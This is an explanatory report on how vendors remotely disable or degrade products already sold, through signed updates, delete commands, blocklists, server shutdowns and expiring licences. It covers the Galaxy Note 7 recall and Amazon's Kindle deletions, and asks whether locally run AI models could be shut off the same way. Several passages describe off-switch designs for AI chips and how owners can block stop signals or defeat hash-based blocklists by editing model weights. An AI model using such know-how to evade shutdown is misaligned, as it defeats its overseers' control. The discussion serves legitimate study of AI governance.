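# Remote disablement and forced degradation of devices already sold, and whether locally run AI models could be switched off the same way

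## What is remote disablement, and how does it reach a device?

Remote disablement is when a vendor or public authority, acting from a distance, makes a product that a customer already has stop working. For example, a phone might no longer charge after a software update. Forced degradation reduces what a product can do without the owner's free choice but leaves it partly usable, as when a phone still charges but never fills its battery. Both became practical once makers of phones, e-readers, cars and household appliances began to sell products that keep exchanging data with the company after the sale. Before that, a manufacturer could do little more to get a dangerous product out of use than ask customers to return it.

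Whether an act counts as disablement or degradation depends partly on what counts as the product. If a bookseller deletes a book from an e-reader, the reader still works but the book is gone, so the seller has degraded the device and disabled the book. The definition depends more on consent than on the degree of damage. An owner who remotely locks her own stolen phone uses much the same mechanism as a vendor, but this does not count as remote disablement because the decision is hers. An owner who taps "install" because the screen offers no other button is a harder case, but it seems fair to say she had no free choice.

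Remote disablement might now also be used on AI models that people run on their own computers and phones. If a developer or a government came to think such a model was dangerous, whether anyone could switch it off would depend largely on mechanisms that engineers developed for phones and thermostats.

### Three motives

Vendors disable products to contain a hazard, to enforce a right or to end a service. Containing a hazard is the easiest motive to defend. In December 2016 Samsung announced an update that would stop American Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging and from working as mobile devices, because the batteries were dangerously unstable and some owners had still not returned them (Fortune, 2016). The right being enforced may belong to the vendor or to someone else. In July 2009, for example, Amazon deleted books by George Orwell from customers' Kindle e-readers after a company without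 the rights had sold them through Amazon's store (Los Angeles Times, 2009). Nest Labs decided to end a service when it chose to shut down the online services behind the Revolv hub, a $299 box for controlling lights, locks and thermostats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, investigated that decision (FTC, 2016).

How complete a disablement needs to be depends on the reason for it. If the devices are a fire hazard, every residual unit (a device or copy that still works after the disablement is finished) can hurt someone, including people who never bought one, and the last one per cent may matter as much as the first. A residual copy of an unlicensed book costs the rights holder a little money, which someone can reimburse. A company that ends a service usually has no stake in whether the devices work, and they stop working as a side effect of its decision.

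The same method can serve different motives, though. Google has removed malicious apps from phones with the same kind of command that Amazon used to remove books, and the purpose cannot be determined from the command itself.

### Signed software and model weights

Makers sign software updates so that devices can reject software from attackers. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one character of the file changes, and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature. Each device stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, uses the term "trust anchor" for this stored key together with the limits on what the private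 key's holder may authorise. Buying the device does not give the owner the private key, and whoever holds that key decides, in practice, what the device runs.

Phones can repeat the check every time they start. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes a scheme in which the phone computes hashes of its system software, compares them with signed values, and does not load Android if they differ. The phone also records the most recent version of the system and will not start an older one. This rule is meant to keep attackers from reinstalling a version with known security holes, but it also blocks an owner who wants to undo an update. Some devices let owners install their own keys, as the project's *Device state* permits. Such a device should then start software signed with either the built-in key or the owner's, and warn the user whenever it loads the custom version.

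An AI model stored on a disk is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers to improve its output. To use the model, a separate program reads the weights and combines them arithmetically with what the user has typed. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights are data, like a photograph, so only the program that runs the model can contact the developer, look for a newer version or check a licence.

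Many people use AI models that run on the developer's servers. A locally run model runs on hardware that the user controls. Some locally run models are vendor-managed, meaning that a company installs the model as part of its own product, such as a phone or a browser, updates it and can remove it. These models have a working channel back to the company, much as a phone does. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, copy and alter. A downloaded file of weights has no channel back to a company unless the program that runs it provides one.

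### Pushed updates

Vendors can reach a product after the sale in four main ways: pushing an update, sending a command to delete or block something, withdrawing a server, or letting a permission expire. These methods differ in what the device must do, what the owner can refuse, and what happens when the product cannot reach the vendor. A product fails open if it keeps working without that connection, and fails closed if it stops.

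In a pushed update, the maker or network operator sends the device new software that changes or removes functions. Suppose a maker of electric heaters discovers a fault and wants every heater of one model to stop heating. It writes a version of the firmware, the software that runs the hardware, without the heating function. It signs this version and puts it on a server with a manifest, a small signed file that describes the software and the devices it is for. The manifest can name a vendor, a class of device or a single unit.

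In the architecture of Moran and colleagues, the heater may check the server for updates at intervals, or the server may notify the heater. Notification is quicker, but the server must be able to reach the heater through any router and firewall between them. The heater fetches the manifest and checks the signature against its trust anchor. It also checks that the update applies to this kind of device and is no older than its current software. Then it downloads the new firmware, writes it to storage and, in most cases, restarts into it.

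Moran and colleagues accurately describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". The same mechanism that fixes a security hole can also remove a function. The signature can be used to verify who sent the software and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the owner will like the result.

How much the owner can refuse depends on the kind of product. Moran and colleagues write that firmware updates for the Internet of Things, meaning everyday and industrial objects with a network connection, should work without the user's involvement, while other devices should take account of the user's preferences and consent. One practical reason for the difference is that many of these objects have no screen on which to ask. A thermostat's owner may therefore have to take it offline to avoid an update, while a laptop's owner can often postpone or decline one. The owner of a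 phone that accepts her own key can replace the maker's software altogether, if she knows how.

A mobile operator that distributes updates can also refuse to pass them on. When Samsung announced its Note 7 update, Verizon, the largest American wireless carrier, said it did not plan to send it to its customers, Fortune reported. Samsung's signature made the update valid, but the update could not affect phones that never received it.

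A device that misses a pushed update keeps running the old software with all its functions. Engineers even build in protection for the old version. Moran and colleagues require that a power cut or network failure during an update must not break the device, and one recovery method they give is to keep the previous firmware in storage as a backup. That is sensible for ordinary maintenance, but when a maker is trying to take a dangerous heater out of use, any interruption helps keep it in use. Moran and colleagues' architecture also allows an update to be delivered on a USB stick to a device that never goes online, but someone has to plug the stick in.

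### Delete commands and blocklists

A delete command removes one item from a device without changing the device's own software. Google used one on Android phones in June 2010. In *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, Cannings (2010), Android's security lead, explained that Google sometimes removed apps from its store for breaking the rules, and that it could also delete malicious apps from people's phones and notify the users. Removing an item from a store stops new downloads but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

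*Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) describes the mechanism from the phone's side. The instruction was a message called REMOVE_ASSET, which Oberheide confirmed by watching the phone's GTalkService monitor. The phone had to receive the message, and software already on the phone had to carry it out. Oberheide had assumed that the Android team used the feature routinely, but he gathered from Cannings that this was apparently the first time. He also pointed out a similar command, INSTALL_ASSET, which could install a new app without the owner asking for it, and suspected that people who disliked the removal command would like this one even less. Both commands rely on the same ability to change what is on the phone from outside.

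A delete command works only if the device connects, accepts the instruction and still contains the component that executes it. The Kindle deletions also required a connection. *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (Gawronski and Bruguier, 2009), a complaint that the two Kindle customers brought against the company, quotes an email in which Amazon told a buyer that the book would disappear "upon the activation of the wireless". By that account, a customer who left the wireless off would have kept the book for the time being.

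On current Android phones, Play Protect does this. Google says it checks apps when they are installed and scans the phone periodically afterwards, including for harmful apps from outside Google's store. When it finds one, it may notify the user, disable the app until the user uninstalls it, or remove it automatically. Play Protect is on by default, but the owner can turn it off in the settings, which gives them more control than the update system of a typical thermostat does.

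A blocklist is a list of forbidden items that the vendor publishes and the device checks before it runs anything. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* describes a well-developed example. Developers who distribute Mac software outside Apple's store submit it to Apple for scanning. If the scan finds no known malware, Apple issues a ticket, which the developer usually attaches to the app. If Apple later learns that the app is malicious, it issues a revocation ticket. Macs regularly check for new revocation tickets in the background and then block the app from launching, though it may remain on the disk.

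The attached ticket lets a Mac verify and launch an app without a connection, so a Mac that has been offline since a revocation will keep launching the app. Blocklists of this kind and delete commands both fail open, meaning the software keeps working on a device until the block or command reaches it.

They also have to recognise their target. Apple notes that its ticket system works against known files, which it can identify by their hashes. A slightly altered copy has a different hash and counts as a new file, so Apple also runs XProtect, which matches files against broader patterns and can catch variants the company has never seen. Anyone who wanted to block an AI model by the hash of its weights would have the same problem, because users of open-weight models can edit the weights, and changing even one changes the hash.

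### Server withdrawal

In a server withdrawal, the vendor ends an online service that a device needs, and the device stops working even though nobody has altered anything on it. For example, the Revolv hub's app connected to the hub through home Wi-Fi and a cloud service, so when the company announced that it was ending its services, it also announced that the hub and app would no longer work.

When a vendor shuts down a server, a device that depends on it may stop working or only lose some features, depending on which functions pass through the server. Designers choose those functions before the first unit goes on sale. If a light switch can control a lamp directly over the home network, the lamp keeps working after the service ends, though its owner may no longer be able to turn it on from abroad. The lamp stops working if every command has to go through the server.

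The owner also has no update to decline or setting to turn off, because nobody has sent her anything. Staying offline does not help either, because the product would already have stopped working without a connection. FTC staff raised this problem when they wrote to Nest that making the hubs inoperable would cause substantial injury that consumers "could not reasonably avoid". An owner with the right skills might set up a substitute server, if the device can be made to connect to it, but few buyers of household goods will do so.

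A device that depends on a server stops working when the server is shut down, even if nobody meant to disable the device, as when a company goes bankrupt. In guidance that followed the Revolv case, the FTC suggested that companies ask whether they are selling a device, a service or both, and whether a reasonable buyer would expect the device to have an expiration date. It also described a slower harm, in which a product stops getting security updates and may keep working for years while attackers find more and more ways into it.

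Like the hub, AI models hosted by a developer depend on its servers, and the developer can end access to them by switching those servers off. A model that runs wholly on the user's hardware does not depend on the developer's servers.

### Expiring permissions

An expiring permission is an authorisation that lapses unless somebody renews it, so the product stops by default. Subscription software often works this way. The strictest designs are proposals for AI chips. One of these, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), describes a circuit that holds a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers up. The circuit generates a single-use random number (a nonce) and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission. That party signs a licence for that number and returns it. The circuit checks the signature and raises the allowance. Each authorised operation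 then lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.

The nonce keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. Because the licence limits the number of operations rather than days, the owner can't extend it by setting back a clock.

This mechanism requires more of the device than the others do, because the device must request permission, receive it and verify it before the current allowance runs out. The mechanism fails closed, so the device stops working whether the owner refuses to take part, is in hiding or has a broken network cable. Petrie lists a cut communication link and the destruction of the signing keys among the dangers. If all the keys were lost, the chips would stop permanently. He proposes keeping backup copies of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to deliver the next one by satellite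 or by carrying a storage device to the site.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a chip whose permission has lapsed could fall back on a baseline ruleset, which allows a minimum of computation that no authority can revoke. The lapse would degrade the chip without disabling it. They acknowledge that nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it would tend to stay open.

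Their proposal also shows how a vendor can combine the mechanisms. For example, a control processor could require a new firmware update every three months and block the chip if the update is missing. The owner of an ordinary device can ignore an update and keep using it, but this chip would stop working after the deadline, so the update mechanism would fail closed instead of open.

### Why an owner can block a stop signal

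An update or a delete command has to reach the device to change it, because the product runs by default. The owner can block the command by turning off the wireless, blocking the vendor's address at the router or keeping the device in a shielded room. Petrie and colleagues argue in a footnote that a time-limited licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and can therefore block any positive "stop" signal. Petrie similarly argues that no one can reliably tell chips to stop when they are in unknown locations, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

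A product with an expiring permission stops working unless a message arrives to renew it. The owner can block this message as easily as a shutdown command, but she gains nothing by doing so. To keep the product running, she would have to forge a signed renewal, which she cannot do without the private key. The authority that wants the product off only has to send nothing, which leaves the owner no message to block. Server withdrawal works for the same reason, although the vendor withholds a working service and not just a signature.

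The footnote's standard of reliability is based on an owner who is determined to resist, and most owners are not. What an owner loses by resisting also varies a good deal by product. Keeping a phone offline blocks a disabling update but also takes away most of what makes the phone useful, so stop signals can work rather well on phones despite the footnote's argument. A locally run AI model works without a connection. Offline, it loses extras such as web search but keeps most of its value, so the footnote's argument applies to it almost in full.

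An expiring permission constrains the owner only if she cannot remove the check that enforces it. In ordinary computer software, a skilled user may be able to find the code for the check and delete it, which leaves the vendor dependent on her cooperation. The chip proposals put the check in hardware for this reason. A vendor that decides to add a check after the sale can do so only through an update, which the owner can block like any other.

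### How many devices stop

For mechanisms that depend on a message, a simple model gives the reach:

share disabled = share that connects × share of those that installs

In an invented example, a maker has 100,000 devices in use. During the campaign, 90 per cent of them connect, and 95 per cent of those install the update, which disables 85,500 devices (100,000 × 0.90 × 0.95). Even with both rates this high, 14,500 devices, or about one in seven, keep working. Of these, 10,000 never connected and 4,500 connected but did not install the update.

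A longer campaign reaches more devices, but not those that stay offline for good. Suppose each of the 90,000 devices that ever connect has a one-in-ten chance of doing so on any given day (these numbers are also invented). After t days, the share of all devices that has connected is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^t). That is about 47 per cent after a week and 86 per cent after thirty days, and it never exceeds 90 per cent.

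Where a network operator distributes the update, the model must also include the share of devices whose operators pass it on. If operators serving 30 per cent of the devices decline to pass it on, and their customers are otherwise similar to other operators' customers, the 85,500 fall to 59,850.

Some of the 14,500 residual units lie in drawers and endanger nobody, while others belong to people who heard about the update and turned off the wireless to keep the device. The model treats all these units as interchangeable, so a vendor trying to contain a hazard cannot use it to estimate how many are of each kind. It does suggest that the most determined owners hold a larger share of the remaining units than they did of the original 100,000.

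If the devices needed a permission that expired, and the check held, the vendor could stop the 4,500 by declining to renew, with nothing for their owners to install. The 10,000 that never connect would never fetch a renewal, so they would have stopped when their first permission ran out, quite possibly years before anyone discovered a fault. Harmless units among them would have stopped too, because the vendor couldn't tell a sound unit in a mountain hut from a faulty one that somebody was hiding.

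All of this assumes that someone knows the total of 100,000. A manufacturer knows it at least roughly, because it built the devices and users cannot copy them. It can also learn how many have stopped, since the architecture of Moran and colleagues lets the operator track which devices have installed an update. For software that users can copy, the total is unknown. A developer can count downloads from its own site, but one download may lead to no copies in use, or to thousands if people share it through other sites, office networks and portable disks. If a command removes 85,500 copies of a program or a model, the developer knows that number but not whether it is nearly all of the copies or a small fraction.

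## Did Samsung's updates get the last Galaxy Note 7s out of use?

Samsung's updates did not get every Galaxy Note 7 out of use. By mid-January 2017, owners had returned about 97 per cent of the phones sold in the United States, but thousands of Verizon customers were still using theirs almost two weeks after Verizon released an update that should have stopped the phones from charging. It is hard to tell how many returns the updates caused, because refunds, a flight ban and a lot of alarming news also gave owners reasons to return their phones.

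The Note 7 went on sale in August 2016. Owners soon reported batteries that smoked or caught fire, and on 2 September Samsung said it would recall the 2.5 million phones it had shipped (Pressman, *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*, 2016). The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 1 million phones on 15 September. Its notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016), listed 92 American reports of overheating, 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, including fires in cars and a garage.

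Owners could choose a refund, a different phone or a new Note 7 with a different battery. Some of the new batteries overheated too, and Samsung discontinued the model on 11 October. Two days later a second notice, CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), extended the recall to all roughly 1.9 million Note 7s in the country, including the replacements.

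The figures in the two notices are not quite consistent. The October notice gives 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new, so it can include only 73 of the 92 reported in September. The number of reported burns fell from 26 to 13, and reports of property damage fell from 55 to 47. Neither notice gives a reason. Perhaps someone removed false or duplicate reports, but that is a guess.

According to the October figures, 96 of 1.9 million phones, or about one in 20,000, had overheated in the roughly two months since launch. An owner whose phone had never felt warm could easily decide that she would be fine. Samsung and the CPSC had to consider all 1.9 million phones and the risk to people near them.

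According to Samsung's *Our safety promise*, 700 engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries in the investigation that followed. Samsung and its outside experts concluded that the batteries had caused the fires. Software can't repair a faulty battery, so an update could only change how the phone used the battery or give owners less reason to keep the phone.

### From a charge limit to no charging

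Samsung announced its first restriction on 13 September, two days before the American recall. The battery would charge to no more than 2,100 of its 3,500 milliampere-hours, or 60 per cent, as Yoon (2016) reported in *Samsung encouraging Note 7 replacements*. In South Korea, Samsung took out a newspaper advertisement for owners who might be ignoring the recall. In it, the company called the limit a safety measure, apologised for the inconvenience and said the limit would start on 20 September, according to Lee (2016) in *Samsung's quick fix for Galaxy Note 7 is no full recharge*.

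A battery at 60 per cent holds less energy than a full one, so the limit probably made a fire less likely or less violent, although it did not fix the fault. The owner had to charge the phone more often, but it otherwise worked as before, so someone who liked it could put up with the inconvenience.

Samsung soon began to describe the limit as a way to get owners to return their phones. When it brought the update to Europe, where owners had replaced two-thirds of the phones, its vice-president for the UK and Ireland said the purpose was "to remind" the rest to replace theirs, according to SamMobile, a website about Samsung products. In the United States, Samsung announced the limit on 4 November "to further drive participation" in its refund and exchange programme, which had by then recovered nearly 85 per cent of the phones. American owners would also see a reminder every time they charged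 the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen, so the update was by then partly a safety measure and partly a way to pester them into returning it.

Carriers in some countries went further and cut the phones off from their networks. New Zealand's carriers did so on 18 November, according to NBR's *Spark, Vodafone, 2degrees blacklist Samsung’s Note 7*. They used a list of the Note 7s' IMEIs, the unique numbers that identify handsets. They had long blocked stolen phones this way, but the head of their trade body said this was the first time they had blacklisted a whole model. He thought the phones still in use numbered in the hundreds. Australia's three network operators and the smaller companies that used their infrastructure followed on 15 December, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Samsung Is Cutting The Galaxy Note7 Off From Australian Mobile Networks* (2016).

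Like a server withdrawal, this kind of block doesn't require an update that the owner could decline. It didn't change the battery, so a blacklisted Note 7 could still catch fire while charging. The block removed much of the owner's reason for keeping the phone, but it made people safer only if they then returned it or stopped charging it.

Samsung Canada (2016) announced both approaches together. It said that from 12 December it would limit the battery charge and turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and from 15 December the phones would no longer connect to any Canadian mobile network, except to dial 911. Owners had returned close to 90 per cent of the phones by then. About 4,000 of the 39,000 sold had not been returned, according to Android Central's *Canadians won't be able to use a Note 7 on any network*.

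The American update that Samsung announced on 9 December went furthest, because it stopped the battery from charging and so ended the phone's use as a mobile device. *Samsung to Send Out Note7 Software Update to Totally Disable Charging* (Rash, 2016) pointed out that the phone would still work while plugged into a power supply. An owner could therefore keep it as a small tablet, which is perhaps a reason to call the update a very severe degradation rather than full disablement, but few people buy an $850 phone to use only while it is plugged in.

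### Why the limit came first

Samsung seems to have delayed fully disabling the phones partly because it expected customers to object. In South Korea it kept the 60 per cent limit through December while preparing to disable American phones. *Samsung may not kill off the Galaxy Note 7 in South Korea* (Josh L., 2016) reports that an unnamed industry source told the Korea Herald that consumers would strongly oppose a shutdown and that Samsung might have to wait until 95 per cent of the phones were back. In *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here* (Lee, 2017), a Samsung spokeswoman instead said that the measures differed between markets because the company had to discuss them with regulators and carriers in each country.

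A better argument for the same order, whether or not Samsung had it in mind, is that overriding people's choice is easier to justify after they have had several chances to choose differently. In early November, with 85 per cent returned, about 285,000 American phones were still outstanding. Disabling them then would have cut off many people who were going to return their phones anyway but hadn't got round to it. By late December, the remaining owners had had more than two months to claim a refund and had seen many reminders.

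The hazard was a reason to hurry, though, because faulty batteries were no safer in October than in December, and far more people were carrying them in October. The charge limit made the delay easier to defend because it reduced the risk in the meantime, at least for owners who installed it. If Samsung's only options had been to leave the phones alone or shut them down, it would have had to choose in September, when most owners did not yet have a replacement.

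### Verizon's refusal

Samsung wrote the American update, but the mobile carriers had to distribute it, and Verizon at first declined. In a statement printed in full in 9to5Google's *Samsung officially confirms that it will permanently disable any remaining Galaxy Note*, Verizon cited the "added risk" to owners with no other device to switch to. It did not want to leave them unable to reach family, first responders or doctors in an emergency, especially "in the heart of the holiday travel season". In the same statement, Verizon told customers to stop using their Note 7s immediately.

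That can be consistent, because telling someone to switch off her phone is different from switching it off for her. If she does it herself, she can wait until she has another one, but a company that does it remotely can't see whether she is at home with a landline or alone in a car in the snow.

A rough calculation suggests that Verizon's worry was reasonable. About 133,000 American phones were outstanding in early December. At the rate in the October notice, one in 20,000 over two months, about seven of them would overheat in the next two months, causing perhaps one burn. The true number could be higher, because many of the phones counted in that rate had been in use for only a few weeks, or lower, because of the charge limit. Either way, the shutdown would do as much harm as it prevented if even a few owners badly needed an ambulance and had no other way to call one. Nobody seems to have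 known how many such owners there were.

However, the calculation treats both harms alike. A person who keeps a dangerous phone accepts some risk for herself, but she also exposes neighbours and fellow passengers who haven't agreed to it. Losing the phone mostly affects her. Anyone who gives more weight to harm to bystanders will think Samsung had the better case.

Verizon changed its mind on 15 December. It said it would release the update on 5 January, after the holidays, and gave no explanation for the change, as Pressman (2016) reported in *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*. Verizon (2016) again cited its concern about emergency calls, this time to explain the date. It released the update as planned, according to Android Authority's *Verizon to roll out Galaxy Note 7 battery killing update after all* (2017).

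The other carriers also delayed. Samsung's official starting date was 19 December, but T-Mobile chose 27 December, AT&T 5 January and Sprint 8 January. When Verizon dropped its refusal, its customers got the same date as AT&T's. Rash noted that all of the carriers cited customer safety as their reason, even while they did opposite things.

Samsung could sign the update and set a date, but AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon decided when their customers would get it, and for six days it looked as if Verizon's never would. This gave owners some protection, because a company with different interests had to agree before their phones stopped working, but it also slowed the removal of a fire hazard. A developer who wanted to disable a downloaded AI model would neither need a carrier's agreement in this way nor have its help, since the model can run without any network.

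Canada's arrangement addressed Verizon's concern fairly directly. The Canadian phones could still charge to some extent and dial 911, but lost nearly everything else that might tempt an owner to keep them. The drawback was that the battery still held some charge. Blocking charging entirely deals with the battery more completely, but a phone with an empty battery cannot call anyone unless there is a socket nearby.

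### How many phones were left

Samsung said on 9 December that owners had returned more than 93 per cent of the recalled American phones. If that percentage refers to the CPSC's total of 1.9 million, at most about 133,000 phones had not been returned. In January, Samsung said the share was over 96 per cent, and Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) put it at 97 per cent by the middle of the month.

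| Date | Returned in the US | Phones outstanding, of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | nearly 85% | about 285,000 |
| 9 December 2016 | more than 93% | up to 133,000 |
| January 2017 | more than 96% | up to 76,000 |
| Mid-January 2017 | 97% | about 57,000 |

These estimates cover all unreturned phones, not only those still in use. Some were certainly in drawers, and owners may have thrown others away. The percentages come from Samsung, which had good reason to want them high, although the CPSC accepted the last one. Worldwide, Samsung counted 3 million phones sold and more than 96 per cent returned by 23 January, which leaves up to 120,000 unreturned.

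Pamela Gilbert, a former executive director of the CPSC, told Consumerist that a 97 per cent rate was almost unheard of for a product recall. In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye (2017), who chaired the CPSC, contrasted it with the agency's roughly 400 recalls a year, many of which get what he called a dangerously low response. He credited Samsung and the carriers for a comprehensive recall programme and did not single out the updates.

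### Did the shutdown cause the returns?

On the published figures, the remaining American owners gave up their phones at about the same rate before and after Samsung announced the shutdown. The number of outstanding phones fell by about 53 per cent in the five weeks from 4 November to 9 December, from 285,000 to 133,000, and by about 57 per cent, to 57,000, over roughly the next five weeks. The published percentages are too rounded for the difference to mean much. The American return rate rose by about four percentage points after the announcement, but returns were already coming in quickly, so the rise does not show that the update had an effect.

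This doesn't show that the shutdown had no effect. People who still had a Note 7 in December were presumably more attached to it, or harder to reach, than those who had one in November. One would therefore expect the rate to fall, and perhaps the shutdown kept it up. The figures are equally consistent with the update having made no difference.

The dates suggest that much of any effect came from the announcement. AT&T and Verizon customers did not get the update until 5 January, and Sprint customers not until 8 January, so by mid-January it had been available to them for ten days at most, but they had known about it for weeks. AT&T texted every Note 7 user the date on which the battery would stop recharging. An owner who read the message could get a refund or a new phone before then, and that seems to be what Samsung wanted, since it said the update was meant to increase participation. The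 simple reach model leaves out owners who did this because they returned their phones before installing the update.

Owners also had other reasons to give up the phone. They got a $100 credit if they exchanged it for another Samsung phone, and $25 if they took a refund or switched brands. The US Department of Transportation had banned the Note 7 from aircraft since October, in both hand luggage and checked bags, as Samsung's *Statement on the U.S. Department of Transportation’s new order* (2016) told owners. Passenger trains and some commuter lines banned it too, Rash wrote, and he thought that the update might make little difference to people who could hardly take the phone anywhere. For weeks, airline staff had to warn passengers about the Note 7 before boarding. The department dropped that requirement in January, saying that the public already knew about the ban and citing the high rate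 of returns as evidence, in a text reproduced in BetaNews' *With 93 percent of Samsung Galaxy Note7s returned*.

South Korea is an imperfect comparison because Samsung relied on charge limits there for much longer. The share of phones exchanged passed 90 per cent in late December, while charging was limited to 60 per cent, according to The Investor. Samsung lowered the limit to 15 per cent from 9 January, when about 94 per cent of the phones had been returned, Yonhap reported. The update was not mandatory, and Lee wrote in the Korea Times that some owners kept using their phones because the company could not force them to install it. Even so, Samsung had recovered almost 97 per cent of the phones by March, when it announced that it would disable charging there completely, according to SamMobile.

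Samsung recovered roughly 97 per cent of Note 7s in South Korea without a full shutdown, but about two months later than in the United States. The American shutdown may explain the difference. But Korean owners also had different incentives and did not face the American flight ban, and the Korean numbers are not very reliable. On 20 December, Josh L. reported 140,000 unreturned phones, about a quarter of the roughly 550,000 that Lee says were sold in Korea, yet a week later Samsung claimed that more than 90 per cent had been exchanged.

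Samsung and the American carriers could have measured the effect of installing the update better than this. T-Mobile released it on 27 December and Sprint on 8 January. During those twelve days, both carriers' customers saw the same news and faced the same flight ban, so if T-Mobile's customers returned their phones noticeably faster than Sprint's, the installed update was probably the reason. The comparison would be less useful for measuring the effect of the announcement, which reached both groups.

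### The owners who kept their phones

Pressman (2017) reported on 17 January, in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, that thousands of people on Verizon's network had avoided the update. They were a tiny fraction of Verizon's 114 million subscribers, but that still left many phones that might catch fire. Pressman did not find out how they had done it. Rash had suggested in December that owners might be able to keep their phones working if they knew which update to refuse and how to refuse it.

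Verizon responded by saying it would route every outgoing call from a Note 7 to its customer service department, except calls to 911. Because the restriction was in Verizon's own network, it reached phones that had missed the update. Verizon had objected more strongly than any other carrier to disabling the phones. Its restriction made them nearly useless but still allowed emergency calls, which had been its concern in December. Like the blocks in New Zealand and Australia, however, the restriction did not affect the battery, so a phone that had never installed the last update could still charge.

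Verizon also said that it might bill these customers for the full retail price of the phone. Pressman wrote that they had already received their refunds and had kept their phones. The refund therefore no longer gave them a reason to return the phones, and the threat of a bill was meant to give them one. A company can bill someone who has blocked every update, provided that it knows who the person is.

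Google has since used the milder of Samsung's two methods, releasing updates that reduced the usable battery capacity of some Pixel 4a phones in January 2025 and some Pixel 6a phones in July 2025. Those phones could still charge and make calls, as the Note 7 could under Samsung's first limit.

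## What did Amazon's deletion of Kindle books settle?

No court decided whether Amazon's deletion of Kindle books was lawful. Two customers sued over the July 2009 deletions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*, and Amazon settled within two months. The settlement limits when Amazon may delete a book from an American Kindle.

An Amazon spokesman said the seller had added the Orwell novels through a self-service platform without having the rights to them (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*). When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the copies from its store, deleted them from customers' devices and refunded the price. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement papers cited in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (AFP, 2009).

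Amazon explained the deletion badly. Customer service first told buyers that publishers sometimes withdraw their books, but the spokesman then said this was incorrect. According to the complaint in *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, Antoine Bruguier, one of the two customers who sued, received a $3.20 refund on 16 July that he hadn't asked for. More than eight hours later, Amazon emailed him again, mentioning "a problem" with the book and saying it would disappear. He replied that he liked the book and wanted to keep it. Late the next evening, Amazon told him it had lacked the rights to the book. He asked for an edition it did have the rights to sell, and Amazon sent him a form letter.

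His request was sensible, since the rights holder would have been paid for each copy and the readers would have kept their books. It would also have been cheap to grant. By the end of July, Amazon's store was charging $9.99 for *1984* and $6.99 for *Animal Farm*. Even if all 2,000 Kindles had held both novels, legal copies at full price would have cost less than $34,000.

### What the refunds did not cover

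Justin Gawronski, the other customer who sued, was a 17-year-old student in Michigan who had bought *1984* for 99 cents for assigned summer reading. On 20 July, after reading about the deletions online, he switched on his Kindle. It opened to the last page he had read, and the book disappeared moments later.

His notes survived because the Kindle kept them in a separate file, but they were useless without the text they referred to. The complaint gives the example of a note that reads "remember this paragraph for your thesis".

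The refund gave Gawronski back his 99 cents, but a replacement cost $9 more, and he would still have had to match each note to its passage. His own loss may have been small. The complaint calls his notes "copious", but he described them to the Los Angeles Times as brainstorming and "nothing super concrete" (Kellogg, 2009, *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell*). A refund is based on the price of the book, which has very little to do with how much work a reader has put into it, so someone who had spent months annotating the same edition for a dissertation would also have received 99 cents.

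*Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book* (Helft, 2009) reports that in September Amazon offered the affected customers a new copy with their notes restored, or $30 if they did not want the book. Amazon could therefore undo most of the damage, but the offer came at least six weeks after the deletions, a long wait for anyone who needed their notes for a summer assignment.

### The claims in the lawsuit

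Gawronski and Bruguier sued on 30 July 2009 in the federal court in Seattle. They asked the court to declare that Amazon had broken its own terms of use and had no right to delete any digital content from Kindles. They also made five other claims:

| Claim | What it means | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Accessing or damaging someone's computer without authorisation | Amazon knowingly sent a command that damaged their Kindles |
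| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with someone's movable property without permission | Amazon deprived them of digital books that they rightfully possessed |
| Conversion | Taking control of someone's property so completely that the owner in effect loses it | The same deletion, as an addition or alternative to trespass |
| Breach of contract | Failing to do what one agreed to do | Amazon promised a permanent copy and then removed it |
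| Breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices that harm the public | Amazon misled customers into believing that they could keep their books |

The contract claim looks strongest. Amazon's terms gave paying customers the "non-exclusive right to keep a permanent copy" of a book and to view it an unlimited number of times. The complaint alleged that the terms did not mention that Amazon could delete it.

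However, the same terms said that Amazon licensed the books to its customers. Someone who buys a paper book owns that copy and can keep it, lend it or sell it, while a licence gives permission to use a work on certain conditions. Amazon's licence was supposed to be permanent, so a customer could reasonably think the difference would never matter. Amazon also reserved the right to alter its service, but lawyers argued that this did not clearly cover deleting books, according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*.

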